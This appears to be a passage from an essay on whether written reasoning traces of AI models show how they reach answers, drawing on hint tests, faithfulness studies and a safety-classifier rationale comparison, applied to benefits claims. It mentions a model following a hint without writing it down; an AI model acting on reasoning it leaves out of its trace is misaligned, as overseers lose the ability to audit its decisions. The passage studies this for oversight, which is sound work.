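The case for reading traces depends on the difficulty of the task. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. But if it can solve a long problem only by working through it in text, and it does solve it, then it must have used some of that text to reach the answer. The hint tests may therefore make traces look less informative than they are on problems that require written work.

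Neither score would show that the caseworker's note had decided the case, because a rationale that correctly applies the rules on income and student status would still be legible and complete. Emmons and colleagues state that they don't measure faithfulness, and they exclude wrong answers, which auditors most need to understand.

Many classification tasks also seem too easy for this argument to apply. Liu and colleagues trained some versions of their safety classifier on labels alone and others with written rationales. The average F1 scores differed by no more than 0.7 points at all three model sizes, and at one size the version without rationales did better. A benefits office can make the same comparison by having its model label a set of claims with and without written reasoning. Simple claims will probably get the same labels either way. The trace is more likely to affect the label on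 a claim where the model has to average a year of irregular wages and then apply three exemptions in the right order.
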